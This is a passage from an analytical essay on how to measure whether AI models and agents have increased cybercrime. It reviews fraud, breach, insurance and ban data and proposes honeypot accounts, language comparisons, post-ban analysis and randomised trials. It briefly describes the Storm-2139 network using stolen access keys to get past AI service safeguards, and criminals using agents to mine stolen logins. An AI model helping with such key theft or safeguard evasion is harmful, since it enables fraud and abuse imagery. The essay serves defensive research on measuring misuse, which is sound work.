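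Splitting a total into victims and average loss also helps explain a large increase. According to World Economic Forum figures quoted in Microsoft's press release, cybercrime losses in Africa grew from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, while the number of victims grew from 35,000 to 87,000. The average loss was about $5,500 in both years, so nearly all of the growth came from additional victims. This pattern would be expected if criminals had found a cheaper way to reach more people of the same kind. But arrests also increased across 19 African countries, and police find more victims when they investigate more cases.

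Banks see blocked payments as well as completed ones, so their fraud statistics can be used to detect uplift that defences have offset. Figures based on customers' losses can be misleading because they also depend on how much banks reimburse. The share of stolen money reimbursed to Zelle customers fell from 62% to 38%, which by itself would have raised their losses from $38 million to $62 million for every $100 million stolen.

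Breach reports classify how intruders got in, and their results depend on whose cases they cover. In the break-ins that Microsoft investigated, 28% began with phishing or some other trick. Among attacks that a different Microsoft team flagged to customers, 35% began with phishing and 47% with ClickFix, a trick in which people paste a malicious command into their own computer. Microsoft's data thus put the share of attacks that begin by fooling somebody at either 28% or 82%. Verizon's annual breach report pools cases from many organisations, but it also classifies them by method, so it counts a stolen login the same way whether a person or an AI agent chose it.

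Insurers know how many customers they cover, so they can calculate claims per customer. Their data would be a good source on attacks against companies if they published the numbers of attempted and successful attacks separately. Claims data misses most small thefts, because a business with a $10,000 deductible has no reason to claim for a $2,000 loss. Resilience reported that the best-known AI attacks of early 2026 had not affected its claims, but this is therefore evidence only against a sudden surge in large losses among its customers.

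Blockchain tracing doesn't depend on victims' reports, but it misses criminal wallets that analysts don't recognise and money that stays in banks. The flat income that Chainalysis traced to access brokers doesn't rule out a large uplift. A criminal whose agents break in by themselves doesn't need a broker, so agents could increase break-ins while brokers' income stays flat or falls.

Of these sources, only AI companies' records of banned accounts directly show criminals using AI. But the number of bans also rises when a company gets better at catching people. A company could correct for this by running its current detection system over a fixed sample of old conversations to see how much misuse it missed at the time.

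Ban records can also list the wrong customer as the offender. In 2024, Microsoft discovered a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members used other people's stolen access keys to get past the safeguards on AI services, mainly to make abusive images. When a thief does this, the misuse appears under the key owner's account, and closing that account punishes the victim. The thief can switch to another key and will look like a new offender.

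### Planting accounts for thieves to find

Researchers could create accounts, leak the logins and measure what share get opened, because existing records mostly miss the logins that thieves ignore. Onaolapo's group has done this twice. Visitors opened about 42% of the Facebook accounts it leaked, which gives a baseline from before AI agents.

A new version would use several thousand fake accounts and randomly assign each a language and an apparent value. Some would appear to belong to corporate finance staff and others to pensioners with small balances. Each would contain something that only careful reading would reveal, such as a login for a second fake account, with the username in one email and the password in another. Researchers would leak the accounts in the same places every few months, then record how soon someone logged in, which accounts they opened and whether they used the hidden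 login.

If agents have made low-value accounts worth reading, thieves should open more of them and find more of the logins hidden in them, particularly in languages they used to ignore. With about 600 leaked accounts per round, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share opened from 42% to 50%. They would need more accounts if one buyer opened them in large batches, because repeated visits by one thief provide less information than visits by different thieves.

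The method would miss everything that happens after a thief reads the mailbox, including whether the thief could have kept any money. Real uplift could also show up as fewer visits, because an agent that reads a whole mailbox may be better than a hurried person at noticing that it is fake. Using accounts that are several years old and still receive ordinary email would reduce this risk.

If thieves kept leaving the same share of accounts unopened from one round to the next, and rarely found the logins hidden in low-value accounts, that would be evidence against uplift. This result would be hard to explain if criminals were widely using agents to search the long tail of low-value accounts.

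### Comparing languages before and after a model release

Another test is to compare languages, because AI models became good at different languages at different times. Salima Amira, who runs Microsoft's business in Morocco, says in the Microsoft press release that attackers use AI to tailor phishing to local languages and cultures. If this has increased crime, theft should grow fastest among speakers of the languages in which a new model most improved on what criminals already had.

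Suppose that a model release greatly improves AI writing in one language and barely changes it in a second, which earlier models already handled well. Before the release, thieves rob 10 in every 100,000 speakers of the first language per year and 20 in every 100,000 speakers of the second. A year later, the figures are 18 and 24. The second group's rate rose by 20%, so without the new model the first group's would presumably have gone from 10 to 12. The remaining six thefts per 100,000 are the estimated effect of the release. (All of these figures are invented.)

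The estimate depends on the assumption that the two rates would otherwise have grown at the same pace. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the rates grew at the same pace in earlier years. But they can't rule out a coincidence, such as one country launching a new instant-payment system in the same month. Comparing many languages and several releases would reduce this problem.

This design measures only the part of uplift that comes from language. If agents doubled theft everywhere by reading mailboxes faster, both groups' rates would double and the estimated effect would be zero. An estimate of zero would therefore be evidence against the claim that AI has exposed people whose language used to protect them, but not against uplift in general.

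### What happens after a ban

If criminals depend on AI, losing access to it should reduce their attacks. An AI company that closes many criminal accounts on the same day could share the date and, with suitable safeguards, the web domains or network addresses involved. Banks and email providers could then check whether attacks from those sources fell over the following days compared with attacks from other sources.

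The disruption of Tycoon2FA, a subscription service that stole session tokens as people logged in, shows that such falls can be large enough to see. At its peak, the service accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked each month. In early 2026, Microsoft, Europol and others disrupted it and seized 330 domains. Microsoft later reported sustained declines in several major kinds of phishing, while criminals moved towards tricking people through its Teams chat service.

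A ban on AI accounts would probably have a smaller effect, even if AI were very useful. Banned users can open new accounts, steal keys or download a model. They also keep any software that AI has written for them, such as Zerofot's scanner. If attacks didn't fall after a ban, the criminals might have found a replacement within hours, or AI might never have mattered much to them.

A criminal banned from a company's models should lose some time even if they find a replacement, so researchers should look for a dip in attacks over hours rather than months. They could also compare users who relied on agents to carry out attacks with users who only asked for help with code. If neither group's attacks slowed even briefly across many bans, that would be strong evidence that access to the company's models was not what let them attack.

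Companies usually ban the most active offenders first, and unusually active people tend to slow down anyway, so a drop in crime after a ban may not be due to the ban. A fairer comparison would use accounts the company flagged at the same time but reviewed on different days because its reviewers were busy. Deliberately leaving criminals active for an experiment would be much harder to justify.

### Trials with and without agents

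A randomised trial could directly measure how much agents help with a fixed job. Researchers would recruit people with relevant skills, such as professional security testers, and give each of them the same stealer logs from invented victims, along with copies of banks, shops and email services to log in to. A randomly chosen half would get agents. Everyone would have the same time and budget, and researchers would measure the play money each person collected, minus costs.

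The result would depend largely on the comparison group. If people without agents had to read everything by hand, agents would look impressive because the baseline was weak, just as 54% looks impressive beside 12%. The comparison group should have the scripts, search tools and templates that real thieves already use. A third group with an ordinary chatbot would show how much of any gain came from the agent's ability to act.

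What the trial measures also matters. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues wanted to test AI-written phishing on people but considered it unethical to attack them for real. Instead, they showed one group three AI-written phishing emails and another group three phishing emails from a database of real attacks. Each group also saw two harmless emails. They then asked how suspicious the emails seemed. This is a sensible substitute, but someone who rates an email as convincing in a study may still ignore it at work. Tests of account searching can avoid the ethical problem by using invented victims, but they can't show how real people would respond to a fraudster.

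A small trial that found no difference would prove very little, because people vary a lot in how well they do this kind of work. If the standard deviation of takings were as large as the average, researchers would need about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% gain, and nearly 1,600 per group for a 10% gain. They would need far fewer if each person worked on some logs with agents and others without.

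The strongest evidence against uplift would be a large trial in which people using agents made no more money per hour, after paying for the models, than people using good scripts. The trial would have to use current agents, because a finding about last year's could already be out of date. If only experts gained, that would support the view that AI makes skilled criminals more productive without creating many new ones.

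Even a large gain in the trial wouldn't show that crime had increased. Participants don't need mules to move the play money, the copied bank doesn't change its rules after the first hundred thefts, and nobody risks arrest. A trial might find that agents triple what a person can take from 1,000 logins, even if few real thieves use them that way. Planting similar logs where real thieves would buy them, at around the same time, would show whether any of them were using agents like this.
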